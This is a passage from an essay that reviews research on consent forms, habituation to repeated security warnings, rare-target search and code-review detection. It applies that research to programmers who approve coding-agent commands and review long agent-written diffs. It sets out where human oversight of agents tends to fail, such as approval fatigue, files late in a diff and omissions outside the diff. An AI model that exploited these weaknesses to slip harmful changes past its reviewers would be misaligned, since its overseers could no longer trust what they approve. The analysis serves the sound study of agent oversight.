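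A recent eye-tracking experiment supports the view that layout matters less than attention. In *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) showed 48 people, mostly students, a 2,000-word social media policy in one of three layouts: continuous text, sections that opened with a click, or clickable sections with one-sentence previews. People skipped around most when the clickable sections had no previews, yet they rated that layout the most satisfying. Layout had no significant effect on how many questions they answered correctly, but with only 15 to 17 people per layout, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who looked at the text for longer tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. Looking longer may have taught them more, or people who already cared about privacy may have both looked longer and known more.

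The scores also varied by question. Participants answered correctly 87.5% of the time about personalised advertising, but only 27.1% of the time about two-factor authentication, a login method that requires a second proof of identity. Most people already know that social networks use their data for advertising, and could have answered the first question without reading anything. A high average score may therefore show only that a policy contains what people expect. The planted clauses in NameDrop tested the opposite case, where the important part was something nobody would expect. A harmful command from an agent that usually behaves well is similarly unexpected, so a programmer's general knowledge of what agents do offers little protection against it.

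Expectations also affect what people think they have authorised. In another experiment that the University of Chicago Law School describes, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler had 1,441 people read vague or explicit excerpts from privacy policies about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. The wording had no measurable effect, although there was evidence that people had read closely. Many found the practices highly intrusive but believed that they had agreed to them, including people whose excerpt a judge had ruled too vague to authorise the practice. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the language, while other people draw on their experience and beliefs.

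So a person may read a text carefully and still consent to something other than what it says. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, these readers knew that they were authorising something, but their idea of what they were authorising came partly from outside the text. The same could happen to a programmer who approves `npm test` expecting a typical test run.

### Summaries and false confidence

The largest improvements in the table came from brief summaries on the page itself. Most of the gain was on questions the summaries answered, where people gave 81% more correct answers than the control group. Scores on the other questions did not fall, and with the question-and-answer version they rose by 8%.

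The mobile phone contract gave a less favourable result. The Behavioural Insights Team put a table of seven key points above the 700-word version. People then did 7% better on questions covered by the table and 7% worse on the rest. Some of them seem to have read the table and skipped the contract. Both changes are small, but the second matters because whoever writes a summary also influences what readers overlook. If an agent's summary of the payment-library change leaves out refunds, the programmer may be less likely to find the refund fault than with no summary.

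The shortened contract made people more confident that they understood it, especially the version with the table, although overall scores barely changed. In the trial with the insurance comparison site, confidence was almost unrelated to right answers, with a correlation of 0.02. Xiao and colleagues found something similar for effort. People rated their carefulness at around 5 out of 10 in every layout, even though the eye-tracker recorded large differences in how they looked at the text.

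People in the European Commission study also trusted short, simple terms more than long ones, even though the substance was the same. Endorsements that the terms were fair also raised trust or willingness to buy, particularly when they came from a consumer organisation. In an earlier test for the same study, a shop's own promise to be fair had no positive effect and sometimes made people less willing to buy. An endorsement from an outside body that has checked the terms can be a good reason to accept them unread. An agent's description of its own command is closer to the shop's promise, but the approval prompt presents it as plain information, so people may be less suspicious of it.

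### Medical consent and explaining back

Doctors take disclosure more seriously than online shops do. Patients facing an operation have a lot to lose, rarely make such decisions, and can usually ask questions of someone who knows the answers. If a better form were enough to make people understand what they are approving, we might expect to see that in medical consent.

Some evidence suggests that even in medicine, a better form can hold people's attention without affecting what matters for the decision. Tamar Krishnamurti of Carnegie Mellon University presented research on "patient-centered consent" at a workshop held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Her slides, in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), report large effects on engagement but no differences in "critical decision factors". The new approach may have failed to convey the important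 facts, or people may have grasped them equally well without it. Krishnamurti also listed open questions, including how the type of risk affects the result and whether participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, are reliable. People paid to imagine having an illness may well read a form differently from people who have it.

In a conversation, clinicians can use a more demanding test called teach-back, in which the patient explains the decision in their own words. After describing an operation, the surgeon asks the patient to explain what will happen, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. If the patient leaves out the risk of infection, for example, the surgeon explains it again and asks again.

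Patients are much less able to guess their way through explaining an operation back than through a multiple-choice test, which gives them the options. They also have to decide what is important enough to mention, which comes closer to the grasp of material information that Faden and Beauchamp require. But a patient with a good memory can repeat the surgeon's phrases without understanding them, and one who understands the operation may explain it badly. Asking about a new situation, such as what the patient would do if a fever started at home, helps to tell these cases apart.

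The method also corrects misunderstandings as they appear. This helps the patient but complicates research, because a high final score may reflect the extra explanation more than the original form. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to record the patient's first attempt before anyone corrects it.

Someone could ask the programmer reviewing the payment-library change to explain what now happens when a customer requests a refund. Answering would take a minute or two and would expose a programmer who had only scrolled through the diff. But the questioner has to know the right answer. A surgeon questioning a patient does, whereas it's possible that nobody has read the code the agent wrote. The questioner could instead request a test refund and check whether the software does what the programmer said.

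Asking a programmer to explain back what they are approving is harder when approval prompts are frequent. Even half a minute per prompt could use up all the time the programmer has for careful reading that day, and they might start giving stock answers long before the last prompt.

The disclosure experiments can't show how quickly that would happen, because their participants made only one or two decisions each. But even one earlier trial can affect the result. The Behavioural Insights Team gave each participant two trials in random order, and in the first pair of trials, the effect of the redesigned pages depended on which trial came first. The main conclusions held either way, but for that pair the team reported only the results from each participant's first trial.

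## Experiments with repeated warnings and permission requests

Computers have long shown people warnings about websites, downloads and apps, most of which turn out to be harmless. Security researchers have therefore spent years studying how people respond to repeated, similar prompts.

### How habituation works

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a stimulus as it is repeated. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a mental model of a warning the first time someone sees it, then automatically compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning looks similar, the person pays less attention to it and relies on the model instead. If it looks different, attention returns. The model also fades with time, so people recover some of their attention after a break. A programmer who has approved forty prompts may therefore only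 glance at the forty-first and rely mostly on their memory of the earlier ones.

A tired person responds less to everything, while a habituated person responds less to whatever is repeated but can still notice something new. Rest helps with both, but changing how a prompt looks should mainly help with habituation.

People can also reasonably stop reading prompts when the chance of harm is too small to justify the time. They should start reading again when more is at stake. Habituation involves no such decision. Vance and colleagues describe it in the appendices to their paper as involuntary and unconscious, and mention that researchers have found it even in single-celled organisms. They distinguish it from habit, which is a learned action, such as clicking "yes" as soon as a box appears.

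Habituation and judgement are less clearly separate in the brain. The brain may respond less to a repeated image because neurons respond less for a while after being active, or because it predicts what is coming and responds less when the prediction is right. Vance and colleagues cite research suggesting that both contribute. If so, habituation includes a rough, unconscious prediction of the next prompt's content.

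### Brain scans and eye movements

People start paying less attention to a repeated warning almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people the same security warnings repeatedly while measuring their brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing and continued to fall after that. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) had found a similar decline for images of ordinary software but a steeper one for security warnings, so an alarming subject evidently doesn't keep people's attention by itself.

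To find out whether attention recovers overnight, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, people saw 20 warnings four times in the same form. They saw another 20 warnings in four versions, which used a symbol, a red background, a jiggling motion and a zoom. The 260 daily images also included 20 pictures of software that people had not seen before. By comparing the repeated images with these new ones, the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

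People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about 0.25 with each further viewing of a warning, or 0.75 over the four viewings. About half of that drop was reversed overnight. The brain scans also showed recovery after the first three nights, but no statistically significant recovery after the fourth. Varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline within a day by about a third but did not improve overnight recovery.

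These measurements show habituation directly, but the situation was very artificial because participants saw 160 warnings in a quarter of an hour while inside a scanner. Looking less also may not be a problem, since someone who recognises a warning may need only a glance to respond correctly.

### Three weeks of risky apps

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to see whether people's decisions got worse. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on this list, and the researchers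 warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. Three weeks later, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, while those who saw a design that kept changing refused 76%. In a survey at the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

However, nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true for both groups. The lack of consequences therefore can't explain why the students with the fixed design ended up 21 percentage points lower than the others, but it could explain some or all of the others' 11-point fall.

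This experiment also gives a rough check on Turan's simulation, in which a tired reviewer loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. The students with the fixed design lost 32 points over about 70 warnings, or less than half a point per warning. But they saw only about five warnings a day and had nights and weekends to recover. They were more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings. Someone who answers 70 prompts in one afternoon could lose reliability much faster.

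Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In other experiments, people who had dismissed many ordinary notifications paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, especially if it looked like the notifications. An agent's prompts usually share one design, so people who have approved a hundred requests to list files could pay less attention to the first request to delete files.

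### Attention and comprehension on Android

Unlike the students, ordinary phone users have no list of permissions to refuse. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) measured separately whether people looked at permissions and whether they understood them. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users could accept all of them or cancel.

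In an online survey, 17.5% of 308 Android users said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones. Four of them looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew that the permissions were listed, and the other ten didn't know. Three of those who knew about the permissions said they used to read them but had stopped. One woman had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

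Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three questions correctly, and the average person got 21% right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. The large category headings seem to have caused many of the mistakes. For example, the permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed credit card purchases as knew that it allowed calls.

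People who said they had looked at the permissions scored 30%, compared with 19% for the rest. Even if everyone had looked, most would still have been misinformed. An agent's prompt has the same weakness when it shows a command the person can read but not interpret.

However, a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing user reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before installing the coupon app. Such reviews would not help much with an agent's command, because often only one person sees it.

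### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

People sometimes agree to a request because its design is familiar. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, varied the wording and design of a consent dialog for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it. Polite requests and button labels that suggested the decision was voluntary lowered the acceptance rate, although social psychology research would lead one to expect politeness to raise it.

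Böhme and Köpsell conclude that years of licence agreements have trained people to accept such dialogs blindly. In the terms Vance and colleagues use, this is closer to habit than to habituation, because people have learned to respond to a certain kind of box with a certain action. That action was reasonable when they learned it. As MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out, anyone who declines a licence agreement can't use the software, so people gain little by reading it. The habit becomes a problem when a dialog that offers a real choice looks like a licence agreement. Softer wording may have reduced acceptance partly by making it clear that people could say no.

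A more recent experiment suggests that habit is only part of the explanation. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) randomly varied the banners that ask website visitors to accept cookies, the small files that sites use to track them. Even when the design did not steer them, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time, though some of them may not have minded. Placing the other options behind extra clicks also strongly affected their choices. Habituation can't explain that effect, since people don't need to pay extra attention to see that refusing is more work. If approving an agent's command takes one key and refusing it requires a written reason, many approvals could also result from the extra work of refusing.

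### Why people miss rare dangers

Even people who are looking for a danger miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

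The main reason is that people have to decide when to stop searching. They tend to speed up after right answers and slow down after mistakes. When almost every picture is empty, "nothing there" is almost always right, so they get faster and rarely make a mistake that would slow them down. They also become more reluctant to say "yes" to a doubtful shape, because such shapes have nearly always turned out to be nothing.

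Some of the misses may be slips of the finger. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that even when people could correct themselves, they still missed many rare targets in more complicated images, such as X-rays of luggage. The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

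Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so airports insert fictitious threats. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener presses a button if they see it. The system then displays a message that the threat was fictitious, or that they missed one. Screeners therefore find threats more often and learn about mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, and airports get an estimate of each screener's detection rate. A 2007 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues supports this approach. Short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

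Fictitious threats might have to be fairly common to make much difference. In the 2005 experiment, the miss rate fell by about half when the share of pictures with a tool rose from 1% to 10%. A programmer who answers 100 real prompts a day, nearly all harmless, would need about 11 fictitious dangerous ones to reach 10%. Answering them would take time, and the software would have to ensure that none could ever run.

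### From images to commands

These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to text, because some misses in text are failures of understanding that more searching wouldn't fix. People searching for a tool know what one looks like and will usually recognise it if they look straight at it. A harmful command has no typical appearance, and a programmer can read every word of it without seeing the danger.

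The explanation for the effect does apply to text, though. A reviewer reading a diff also has to decide when to stop, and learns from experience that stopping early is usually fine. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) tested a task closer to approving prompts. They had people process emails in a simulated office job, with attacks hidden in 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages. Attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%. It is therefore reasonable to expect people to miss a larger share of harmful commands when these are rare, but the experiment can't be used to predict how much larger. Harmful requests from a well-behaved agent may also be far rarer than 1%.

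### Designs that make people look

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways to direct people's attention to the most important line of a dialog. They paid people to review online games, one of which seemed to need a browser plug-in. A dialog that looked like part of Windows then asked for permission to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

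With an ordinary dialog, 63% of people installed the plug-in when the publisher's name was real and 61% when it was a misspelled fake. One alternative design made people retype the publisher's name before installing. In another, a yellow highlight moved to the name and the install button stayed disabled for five seconds. With either design, just under a third of people installed the plug-in from the fake publisher, while about 60% still installed it from the real one.

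Noticing the false name didn't always lead people to refuse. Of the 96 people who had to retype it, 31 installed the plug-in anyway, and 23 of those could pick out the false name from a list afterwards. In earlier tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Making approval harder can also reduce approvals of harmless requests. In a second experiment, a game asked for permission to use files on the computer. Requiring people to retype the permission cut approvals of a harmless request from 57% to 23%, though only about 30 people saw that version. Extending the delay from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of harmless requests as much as approvals of harmful ones.

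In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people repeatedly dismiss the same dialog as fast as they could for several minutes. One line showed a useless count of how many they had dismissed, until it changed to an instruction to click "no". With the ordinary dialog, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared. High-contrast yellow text on black, which had worked well on people who saw it only once, barely improved on that, at 15%. The designs that slowed people down did much better. The instruction was followed by 59% of people who saw the highlight with a delay, 58% of those who had to move the mouse across the line (a "swipe"), and 73% of those who had to retype it.

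*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by the same group, varied the number of repetitions. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third as repetition increased. It also fell with some of the other designs, but not with swiping or retyping, the two that forced people to interact with the line itself.

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment for the ordinary dialog and the swipe. The table gives the share of people who clicked "no" at the first opportunity.

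| Design and study | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, Busse and colleagues | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Swipe, Busse and colleagues | 55% | 44% | 37% |

In the replication, swiping still worked better than the ordinary dialog, but unlike in the original study, it became less effective with repetition. This may be because people learned to swipe without paying much attention to the words underneath. The median time to answer a dialog with a swipe fell from 32 seconds to under 5 after 20 repetitions.

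Busse and colleagues also ran a version with bonuses, in which 1,236 people decided whether to open messages. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correctly signed message they accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted one from an unknown sender. The bonuses reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Twenty repetitions raised the share of wrong choices by 16 points with the ordinary dialog but by about 1 point with the swipe. Swiping worked better here than in the replication.

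Even small stakes make people more careful, so their inattention to repeated dialogs is at least partly under their control. This fits records of real browser use, in which people heed some warnings far more often than laboratory studies would suggest. However, participants in these experiments had nothing to do but answer dialogs. Programmers answer prompts while trying to get something else done, so they have less attention to spare and more reason to say yes.

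Someone building an approval prompt could borrow several of these designs, but they take longer to answer. After 20 repetitions, answering with a swipe took about 2.7 seconds longer than answering the ordinary dialog, which adds up to about 8 minutes over 180 prompts. Retyping takes even longer and annoyed participants, so it makes more sense for the few irreversible actions.

All of these designs also require someone to know in advance which line matters. If an agent asks to delete a database, making the programmer type the database's name directs their attention to what they need to check. Typing `npm test` wouldn't do this, because the prompt doesn't show the script that the command runs.

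## Experiments on what code reviewers notice in long changes

In a code review, usually nobody knows in advance which line matters, so reviewers have to find it, sometimes among hundreds of others. They are well equipped to do so because they can read code, their task is to look for faults, and they expect to find some. Someone signing up for a social network has none of these advantages. If trained reviewers miss many of the faults in a long change, people who are less skilled or less suspicious will probably miss more.

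Code review also makes people's behaviour easier to interpret. Someone who accepts a bad privacy policy may have noticed the bad clause and not cared. Reviewers lose nothing by pointing out a fault, so if they don't mention it, they most likely didn't notice it.

### How researchers measure detection

In a typical experiment, researchers plant faults in a code change and ask developers to review it in a web browser that shows the old and new code side by side. The developers comment on any problems they see, and a fault counts as found if a developer describes it in a comment close to it. Afterwards, the researchers often reveal the faults and ask the developers why they found or missed them.

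The main measure is the detection rate, which researchers in this field call effectiveness. Some researchers also count false alarms, which are complaints about code that works. A reviewer who objects to nearly everything will catch many faults but waste other people's time.

These experiments may underestimate reviewers, since participants don't know the code, usually can't run it, and aren't harmed if they miss a fault. In other ways the experiments make the task too easy. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 92 developers completed a short warm-up review, but only 50 finished the two longer reviews that followed, and those were probably the more patient ones. The code contained 22 faults in about 750 lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Reviewers may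 do worse in everyday work, where serious faults are rarer and so easier to miss.

### The order of the files

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. In a talk summarising earlier research, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that in almost 40% of their moves between files they went to the next one in the list.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in a code review affects what reviewers find. They first examined the comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. The correlation was fairly weak, at about −0.2. Comments are also an imperfect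 measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and have nothing to say about it.

They then ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change to five files of about 50 lines each. Nobody told the participants that the change contained two faults, one in the first file and one in the last. The researchers swapped the first and last files for about half of the participants.

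One fault was in a discount calculation. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave no discount to customers at level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the fault. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The other fault was a missing `break`, an instruction that stops a program from continuing into the next case in a list. Position made less difference to whether people found this fault. In the first file, 26 of 50 (52%) found it, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

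Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two faults take different amounts of mental effort to find. Programmers can recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, even if they don't fully understand the code around it. One participant who found it had made the same mistake before and now checks for it every time. To find the discount fault, a reviewer has to read the comment, work out what the code does and compare the two, which is harder when attention is running low. This explanation is plausible, but two faults are too few to establish it. About half of the participants found each fault, so the familiar one wasn't easier to find overall, but finding it depended less on where it was.

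Reviewers had the last file on screen for 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 minutes for the first. When the researchers asked whether the position of the discount fault had influenced them, 73% said no. The change was only about 250 lines long, so position could matter more in a 1,500-line diff, where reviewers may reach the last file after several hours of reading.

Two later papers have misreported the size of this effect. Fregnan and colleagues found that the *odds* of noticing the discount fault were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds compare the number of people who found the fault with the number who missed it, which was 34 to 22 when the file came first and 18 to 32 when it came last. The chance of finding the fault was about 41% lower. Rahman, Codabux and Roy write in *Does Order Matter?* (2026) that faults in the first file were 64% more likely to be found, and in *Breaking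 the Alphabet* (2026) that developers were 64% less likely to detect faults in the last file. Neither paper mentions that the effect was clear for only one of the two faults.

The two papers by Rahman and colleagues draw on the same 182 software projects but use different data. *Breaking the Alphabet* surveys 1,355 developers for their opinions about file order and does not measure what they noticed. *Does Order Matter?* analyses 330,343 pull requests to see whether files further down the list more often needed fixes later. It counts a file as buggy if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were buggy, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position.

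This is weak evidence that reviewers miss more at the end of the list. The measure labels more than half of all files as buggy, and the next fix may be unrelated to anything the reviewers missed. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the size of the change could also explain part of the difference. On average, buggy files were in position 8.95 and other files in position 8.58, a tiny gap. A more useful finding is that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so many files in a long change may get no visible attention.

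Reviewers also pay less attention to test files. Bacchelli reports that when a change includes both tests and the code that customers use, reviewers are about half as likely to discuss the tests as the other code. In the payment-library change, the test files are the ones that `npm test` runs.

### Longer changes and scattered faults

Baum and colleagues compared short and long changes directly. The 50 developers who finished their experiment, nearly all of them professionals, reviewed a change with 31 displayed lines, then two with 233 and 490. They found 59% of the faults in the short change and 35% in each of the long ones.

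The faults in the long changes might have been harder to find, so the researchers also compared one type of fault across the changes. In the short change, one piece of code moved a column in a table and took the old position first and then the new one, but another piece of code supplied them in the opposite order. Each piece looks fine by itself, so a reviewer has to compare the two to see the problem. Of the 50 developers, 38 found it. One of the long changes contained two faults of the same type. Of the same 50 developers, 19 found one and 16 found the other. Developers found this type of fault about half as often in the longer change.

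Much of the difference may come from reading speed. Reviewers spent about 8.5 minutes on the short change, or roughly 220 lines an hour. They read the long changes at about 520 and 1,230 lines an hour, above the limit of 300 to 500 recommended after the Cisco study. They spent about 25 minutes on each long change, even though one had twice as many lines as the other. The longer one included a lot of code that had only moved, which takes less time to check. People reading online terms similarly spend about the same time on a text whatever its length, although reviewers are much more patient.

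Tiredness or boredom probably mattered too, even within an hour of reviewing. The developers reviewed the two long changes in random order. On average, they spent 30 minutes on the first and found 3.7 faults, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0.

Baum and colleagues also tested whether people with better working memory, the ability to hold several pieces of information in mind while using them, find more faults. They measured this ability by having 45 of the developers remember letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the faults that required combining information from several places, with a correlation of 0.24. For all other faults, the correlation was practically zero. Time spent on the review was a better predictor of how many faults people found than memory was, even for faults that required combining information. A team would therefore probably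 gain more by giving reviewers enough time than by choosing people with good memories.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether splitting up a change makes it easier to review, using 28 professional developers and students. The researchers planted three faults in about 100 lines of changes to a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The changes gave one of the enemies new behaviour and also reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants reviewed everything in one pull request, and the other half reviewed two pull requests, one for each purpose.

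Splitting the change didn't help people find more faults. Those with a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42, and those with two found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection. Both groups took about 14 minutes. The group with two pull requests raised one false alarm, compared with six in the other group. It also suggested more improvements to the code, 19 compared with 7, but this difference was not statistically significant.

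Di Biase and colleagues gave both groups the same amount of code and changed only how it was divided, so their results don't contradict those of Baum and colleagues, whose developers did better when they had less code to read. If an agent submits the 1,500-line payment change as fifteen pull requests of 100 lines each, someone still has to review 1,500 lines. But the reviewer can more easily take a break between parts, or give the refund part to a colleague who knows how refunds work.

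### Security flaws that nobody asked about

What reviewers notice also depends on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. About 70% of the developers had at least three years of professional experience.

The code had two security flaws. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break quickly. The researchers asked all participants to take the review seriously and also mentioned their interest in security issues to some. They gave two further groups this information and a checklist of security questions. The table shows how many people in each group found each flaw.

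| Instructions | Password in the log | Outdated scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-question checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

For the two flaws combined, people doing an ordinary review found 12%, and people looking for security issues without a checklist found 54%. Braz and colleagues write that security instructions made people eight times more likely to detect a flaw, but this is again a ratio of odds. The detection rate was between four and five times as high.

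The low rate in ordinary reviews was partly due to people not thinking about security. Those who missed the password in the log most often said they had concentrated on something else, such as the structure of the code. The only person who found it in an ordinary review worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Some people also thought that security was someone else's job. One who missed the outdated method had assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". Nobody checks for security problems if the security specialists also assume that the reviewers have already done so.

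Reviewers who were told what to look for still didn't detect almost half of the flaws, often because they overlooked them or didn't know enough about security. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had found something similar in an earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), on code that didn't check what users typed in. Telling reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability helped, but many still couldn't find it unless the code showed signs of a well-known attack.

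Asking reviewers to look for security flaws may also make them overlook more faults of other kinds. The 2022 experiment could not test this because the researchers had removed all other problems from the code. An instruction to look for everything at once might work no better than an ordinary request for a review.

The checklists made no significant difference, even though the shorter one covered both flaws and included nothing irrelevant to the change. The instruction to look for security issues may already have provided most of the benefit. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested checklists as a way to reduce the mental effort of reviewing and, according to the research magazine Horizons, found that they can make the search for errors more efficient. The two results are compatible, since a checklist may save reviewers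 time without helping them find a flaw they are already looking for.

### Which faults get through

The experiments included too few planted faults to rank them reliably by difficulty. But the faults that reviewers often missed tend to be ones where the code on the screen looks reasonable and a reviewer can see the error only by comparing the code with something else.

The information a reviewer needs to notice a defect is sometimes in another part of the program. Reviewers found fewer of the swapped positions in a long change, where the two conflicting pieces of code can be far apart. Review tools make such comparisons harder by showing mainly the lines that changed. Baum and colleagues initially displayed at most four unchanged lines above and below each edit, similar to what developers see at work. When reviewers can't see the rest of the program, they may assume that it solves the problem.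 One developer who missed the outdated scrambling method in the study by Braz and colleagues had expected that another part of the software could configure it.

Omissions can be hard to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. An omission is easier to see when the reviewer knows where the missing code belongs, as with the missing `break`. People couldn't spot the missing discount at level 2 that way and had to compare the code with the written rule. If nobody has written the rule down, the reviewer has to know what the customer wanted.

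Code can also follow normal practice and still do the wrong thing. Programs routinely record the details of a database error so someone can investigate later. The code in the experiment did this, but the details included a password.

A single line in the payment-library change could combine several of these difficulties. Suppose the agent's only edit to the code for refunds is this:

```
- oldPay.refund(order.id, amount)
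+ newPay.refund(order.id, amount)
```

The edit replaces the old library with the new one, as the programmer requested. But another file, which the diff doesn't show because the agent didn't change it, sends the refund request again if the payment company takes more than five seconds to answer. The old library ignored the repeated request, but the new one pays again, so some customers are refunded twice whenever the payment company is slow.

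A programmer could read all 1,500 lines of the diff carefully and still miss this, because the other half of the problem is outside the diff. The automated tests would pass if they always receive an immediate answer, and requesting a test refund would probably reveal nothing for the same reason. A reviewer would have to ask what happens if this line runs twice, then find the file that repeats the request and read how the new library handles repeats. Someone who has dealt with double payments before might think to ask, much as the bank employee thought of passwords in logs.

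For faults like this, knowing what to ask is more useful than reading more slowly. A reviewer who doesn't know that refunds can repeat may never find the problem, however long they spend on the diff.

### Guided order and visual diffs

Researchers have proposed many tools to help code reviewers. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, examined 139 papers published up to 2019 and concluded that most evaluations of such tools had not involved human subjects. A tool that performs well on old review records may still fail to help reviewers find more faults.

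Researchers have tested one proposal, reordering the files, on people. Baum and colleagues expected that placing related pieces of code next to each other would make reviewing more efficient, because reviewers would have less to keep in mind. Their results leaned in that direction but were inconclusive. They had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but only 50 finished.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most critical files first. This makes sense if someone can tell which files are critical, but other files must then come last. If attention declines during a review, the new order may only change which faults people miss. That would still be an improvement for the payment-library change, where a missed fault in the refund code would do more harm than one in the help pages. However, if the agent that wrote the code also chooses the order, any file it wrongly considers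 unimportant will appear where reviewers are least likely to examine it closely.

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent alternative, a tool that maps the main parts of a whole program and the connections between them, then highlights what an agent has added, modified or removed. Users can start with an overview and zoom in on individual parts. Twelve people who regularly use coding agents, including software engineers and doctoral students, tried it for a week on their own projects.

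Several people noticed things in the map that they might have missed in an ordinary diff. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The map showed that something had disappeared, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to divide a website's code into separate modules, but the map showed no new parts, and the website was broken when this person ran it. In both cases something was missing, and the map showed this by counting what the agent had added and removed.

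Ten of the 12 participants said the tool made them more confident in their understanding of their code, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues consider this a good result because the tool is meant to help people judge for themselves. But confidence can be a poor guide to understanding, as it was in the experiments with privacy policies. The study of visual diffs had no comparison group and no planted faults, so it can't show whether participants found more problems than they would have without the map, or how many they missed.

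Fregnan, Baum, di Biase and Braz and their colleagues all measured detection on code written by people, so their detection rates may not carry over to code written by agents. Sahni and colleagues point out that developers may see what an agent changed without knowing why, whereas changes made by people tend to come with more of that context. Reviewers may also be more suspicious of an agent than of a colleague, or less suspicious if its previous changes have worked.

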